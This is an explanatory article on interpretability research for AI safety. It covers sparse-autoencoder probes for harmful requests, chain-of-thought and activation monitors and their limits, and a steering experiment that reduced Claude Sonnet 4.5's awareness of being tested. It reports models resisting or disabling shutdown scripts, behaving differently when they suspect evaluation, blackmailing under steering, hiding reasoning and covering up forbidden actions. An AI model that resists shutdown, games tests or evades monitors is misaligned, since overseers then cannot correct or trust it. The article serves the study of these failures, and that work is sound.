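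Role-play also makes test results ambiguous. One test in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding a facility under the White House. If the model lies, it may only be following the instruction to play that role. Prompts can also change what a model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be sincere. Researchers can vary the situation and see how the model's behaviour changes, but this takes careful work. Until they have better examples of deception, a high score on existing tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch a model that is really scheming.

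### Black-box methods have gaps too

Smith and colleagues note that many of these problems also affect black-box methods, such as asking a model "did you just lie?" These methods use only the model's inputs and its written output or reasoning. Their observation supports one of Nanda's main complaints in the 2025 post, that people rightly saw the flaws in black-box methods but overlooked equally basic flaws in interpretability. He called this an "isolated demand for rigor".

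An obvious weakness of black-box tests is that models can often tell when they are being tested. Nanda listed several ways to make the tests stronger. A second model can check the first one's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for suspicious intentions. Researchers can edit that reasoning so that the model believes it has already ruled out being in a test. They can ask many copies of a model that cannot coordinate the same question and look for inconsistencies. They can also set up tempting opportunities to misbehave.

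One commenter replied that interpretability and black-box methods still differ in principle, because if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same results on every test, only a look inside might tell them apart. This is a good argument for having some access to a model's internals. But the commenter also noted that two models that behaved safely on every possible input would both be safe. The danger lies in untested inputs. Nobody knows whether black-box methods miss more in the situations they don't test than interpretability does in the parts of the network it doesn't explain.

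Another reader suspected that black-box methods look better in research than they would in practice. Companies work hard to make a commercial model sound friendly and honest, so its words may become a poor guide to what is going on inside. Nanda agreed in principle, but said he had chosen methods he thought could work despite this pressure.

Nanda was more hopeful about chain-of-thought monitoring than some of his readers. He argued that a model working at the limit of its ability probably has to write down its intermediate steps, where a monitor can read them. A researcher who works on containing untrusted AI systems objected that future models may reason in an internal form that people can't read. Recent evidence strengthens this objection. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving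 problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI also found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These findings make it more urgent to look inside models, but interpretability is still incomplete.

### The limits of the claim

Nanda still wanted researchers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because even a method that misses a lot is useful if it catches things that others miss. If two monitors each miss 20% of deceptive acts and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of those acts get past both. But if they miss the same acts, the second monitor adds nothing. A tool that reads activations may miss different acts from one that reads text.

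His pessimism about high reliability also applies mainly to superintelligence. He expected the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society to be much easier to evaluate and control, and thought helping with those would be enough to justify the research. He wanted to know whether researchers could catch a model actively scheming against its operators. He did not want models to be incapable of deception, since a model has to be able to imitate a deceptive person. He told 80,000 Hours that no method could guarantee that a neural network would never scheme, just as nobody can guarantee that a particular human will never betray them.

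His forecast covered only what human researchers could achieve, and he did not feel able to predict the results of "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center". He thought such a workforce of AI researchers might well exist before superintelligence. It might make unexpected breakthroughs, or simply inspect every SAE feature in detail, though he would rather it worked on supervising and controlling other AI systems. People would also need to be able to trust these AI researchers, or at least control them.

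By August 2026, AI agents could find training methods that reduced ten measurable alignment failures in small models, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while human researchers, who had no chance to revise their ideas, closed 20%. This makes Nanda's exception more plausible, but the agents could use benchmarks to check whether a fix worked. Chen and colleagues contrast such work with tasks that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. Ruling out deception is much closer to those tasks than to reducing a failure that a benchmark can measure.

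## What he proposes instead, and the case against it

In early 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs), its main research tool the year before, were useful in practice. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to expose a scheming model, they should already make some smaller job easier.

### Looking for harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, reported in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* on using SAEs to recognise when a user asks a chatbot for help with something harmful. The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, s = w·x + b, where a high s means "harmful". An SAE probe computes the same kind of sum, but over a small number of the SAE's entries. The team expected SAE probes to do better on unfamiliar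 data, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text, but the task was only to count its words. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training data.

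The team measured the chance that a probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe using a single SAE entry could not fit its training data. SAE probes using about 20 entries were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

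Part of the problem was reconstruction error. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's reconstructions, the share of pairs it ranked correctly fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The drop on unfamiliar data was from 0.999, so the probe ranked about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in 1,000.

The test put SAEs at a disadvantage in two ways. First, the linear probe scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement. Second, the team had used SAEs to clean the data. One of the best SAE entries responded to question marks, which distinguished the two sets because only the harmless one contained questions. Correcting this removed a shortcut that the linear probe would probably have learned.

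Kantamneni and Engels (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAE probes in difficult conditions that gave them a better chance of outperforming other probes: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, wrong labels, and unfamiliar data. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but combining them with ordinary methods was not consistently better than combining ordinary methods alone. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare them with.

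However, researchers at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biology-related misuse, and another group found one in detecting personal information, though not when the data was only in English.

### What SAEs were good for

SAEs did better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, one group trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to find it, with some help from SAEs. Nanda's team praised the exercise but noted that the investigators had the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents, so a good search of the text could also find the goal.

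Another example came from a project the team supervised. Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were using SAEs to study why models make things up, and happened to find entries that responded to people or things the model could recall facts about. Strengthening or weakening these entries could make a model invent an answer when it would otherwise have answered "I don't know", or answer "I don't know" to an easy question.

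The team concluded that SAEs were useful for discovery, but not useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. It stopped prioritizing SAE research and kept SAEs as one tool among others.

By mid-2025 Nanda was dividing interpretability into three kinds of work by risk and reward. Applied interpretability, which uses proven methods to meet current needs such as monitoring for misuse, has the lowest risk and the smallest benefit. Model biology, which looks for the main causes of a model's behaviour, is riskier, but its findings could matter more. Ambitious reverse-engineering has the largest potential benefit and the lowest chance of success.

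### Research with a test attached

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team proposed a way to choose and check projects. Each project should have a North Star, a real safety goal such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Researchers can't study those models yet, so they also need a proxy task, an objective test on a current model. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would convince the researchers that they had moved closer to the North Star.

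SAE reconstruction error fails this criterion, because nobody could say what a lower error made possible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later supported the team's view by testing four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variance but found only 7–9% of the features.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal.

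Researchers can also start from curiosity, but the team wants them to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then find a task that tests what they have learned. One such project compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks. The base model could also backtrack when given the "Wait", so perhaps it only lacked the ability to identify when to do so. The researchers tested this by generating text with the base model and using the reasoning model to determine when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

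The team also wants researchers to try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems. The team read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated that shutdown took priority, it complied every time. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction.

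### What happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example came from Anthropic. When the company ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Henry (2026), summarising the company's system card in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reports that the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, and said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them.

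Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector to weaken this suspicion:

1. **Compare two prompts.** The researchers recorded the model's activations for a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and for a matching sentence introducing a real one. The difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction v.
2. **Subtract the direction.** While the model worked through a test, they replaced its activations x with x − αv, where α sets the strength of the change.
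3. **Repeat the tests.** The model mentioned tests less often, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

Nanda's team was struck by how simple this was. A vector made from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well as anything from SAEs, although researchers had hoped that SAEs would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work. The team also had no detailed account of how Sonnet recognised tests.

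The 8% does not estimate how often Sonnet would misbehave in real use. According to Henry, some vectors produced rates of 8–9%, but most settings gave 0–5%. Nanda's team also noted a possible confound. The vector might contain concepts related to misalignment as well as test awareness, in which case steering with it could have caused the bad behaviour directly. They didn't think this had happened. Steering along random directions had no such effect, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would cause the bad behaviour. But a random direction would probably not contain a misalignment concept either, so this control does not rule out the confound.

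Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Even with steering, Sonnet did no worse than its predecessor, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the 0%, but it does not show that Sonnet was hiding a plan.

Nanda's team does not call this work interpretability in the strict sense, since the researchers used the model's internals to control it rather than to understand it. The team has widened its own scope to anything that uses a model's internals or tries to explain its behaviour. It does not want all ambitious work to stop. It considers reverse-engineering one bet among several and wants to judge it, like everything else, by results on tasks. When asked whether they were giving up, the team members answered that they technically were giving up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on their goal of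 making advanced AI go well.

### Whether breakthroughs can be planned

Richard Ngo, who had defended interpretability research in 2023, objected in the comments. He thought planning research around its expected impact steers people away from important discoveries. He argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them, and that requiring their work to have an impact within ten years would have made things worse. Ngo also feared that pragmatic interpretability would drift from making models safer towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders.

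Rohin Shah replied that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people reasonably expect it to reduce the risk from AI substantially. Monitoring a model's chain of thought, for example, could prevent a catastrophe, even if nobody could be sure in advance that it would. Someone who appears to be Nanda agreed. He did not expect anything to "solve" alignment, but did expect this kind of work to greatly reduce risk. A radically new approach might achieve more, or waste a lot of time.

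The post acknowledges that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, and members of the team disagree about how much undirected science the field needs. The team wants some researchers to do undirected science but expects too many to choose it because they enjoy it. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence against this view, because citing them leaves out everyone who followed their curiosity for years and found nothing.

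The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Ngo did not think disaster was certain without a deep theory of intelligence, but he thought practical safety work would need luck to help and could easily do harm. Shah accepted that any particular project might backfire but expected the total effect to be clearly positive. This dispute is about safety research in general, so better interpretability results would do little to settle it.

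### The case for full understanding

On 5 December 2025, four days after the team's post, Leo Gao disagreed in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), arguing that full understanding is still worth pursuing. Gao had led OpenAI's large SAE study but was giving only his own opinion. He compared full understanding to a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer look inside a running program. Programmers who instead print out a few values at a time can stay confused for a long while, but with a debugger they may quickly discover that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao expected a similar benefit when researchers cannot tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it is scheming.

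He also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future systems if its developers know why it works, and that this knowledge gives them a better chance of noticing beforehand if it is going to fail.

Gao rejected the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from written explanations, then see how much worse the model performs. This answers Nanda's complaint about smuggling, because the predicted values must come from the explanation itself. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao and others can think of, so researchers use weaker ones.

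As evidence of progress, Gao cited OpenAI's work on networks with few connections. The 2022 circuit for choosing "Mary" over "John" used more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. The new circuits explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the researchers had to train special models to get them, and Gao only guesses that the approach will extend to existing models. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, a 2018 model.

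One commenter replied that no human could hold all the detail in a modern AI system, and that even a perfect answer to one question would require proof that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. If ambitious researchers would accept well-supported answers without proof, the commenter did not see how their goal differed from the pragmatic one. Another reader thought that pragmatic tools would eventually stop helping, because using them to correct a model also encourages reasoning that the tools can't detect. Deeper understanding might let developers fix the cause instead, which would be an advantage if it arrived in time.

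### Which models to practise on

One reader supported using tasks but doubted that today's models offer the right ones, because future systems may know researchers are studying them and may be scheming. For example, researchers can write the start of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and let the model continue. This works surprisingly well now, but a smarter model may recognise the trick. The reader preferred to test methods on models deliberately built to resist them.

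One of the post's authors thought purpose-built models were useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that open-ended exploration of them would reveal much about real models. When a real model already shows the problem, as Sonnet 4.5 did, the author would much rather study that model. The reader largely accepted the point about exploration but still wanted method developers to concentrate on purpose-built models. The reader's view seems right for methods meant to catch a model that resists inspection, because success on a cooperative model is weak evidence that a method will work on a resistant one.

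### Whether the failure was foreseeable

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for publicly changing course, but thought anyone could have foreseen the outcome. He had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda, because he was sceptical of it. He blamed the field's long commitment on a culture of "genius worship", particularly of Olah.

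The 2021 omission shows that Hendrycks was not judging only in hindsight. But a risky bet can fail without having been a bad one. To show that this one was bad, Hendrycks would need to argue that the same researchers could have done more good elsewhere.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Lindsey's team works much as Nanda's team recommends, but uses tasks mainly as a final check. Its Sonnet 4.5 work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. The model blackmailed people more often, and the team then investigated why. Lindsey is wary of focusing on a measurable target too early. In this case, searching for the vector that produced the most misaligned behaviour would have been a mistake, because the resulting rate would have depended more on the search than on the model.

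Nanda's team replied that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, in which there is almost always something interesting to find. Most researchers have neither advantage. This is a fair defence of time limits for others, but it means that the team's best example supports only the rule that a discovery should pass a practical test before anyone relies on it, not the stronger rule that researchers should choose a task at the start.

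Nanda does not appear to have published a new statement of his goals in 2026. Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued a full account of how networks work, has moved in the same direction as him. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the past year the team had shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does basic science, studying how models think at several levels of detail.

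One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's alignment. It has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms, but is making progress in translating activations into text.

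*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one way to do this. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so, and the researchers checked these findings with other methods. AI agents with this tool were also better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents using other methods. They could succeed without the model's training data, which rules out the shortcut that had weakened the earlier auditing game.

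Anthropic's decision lends Nanda's position some support, but it was not independent, since Lindsey had commented on a draft of the DeepMind team's post. The teams' reasons also differ in emphasis, with Nanda's stressing its disappointment in what ambitious work had achieved and Anthropic's stressing the urgent need for interpretability in safety work. Not everyone in the field has moved this way, and Cammarata now thinks the prospects for understanding networks may be far better than he had feared. Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating activations into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
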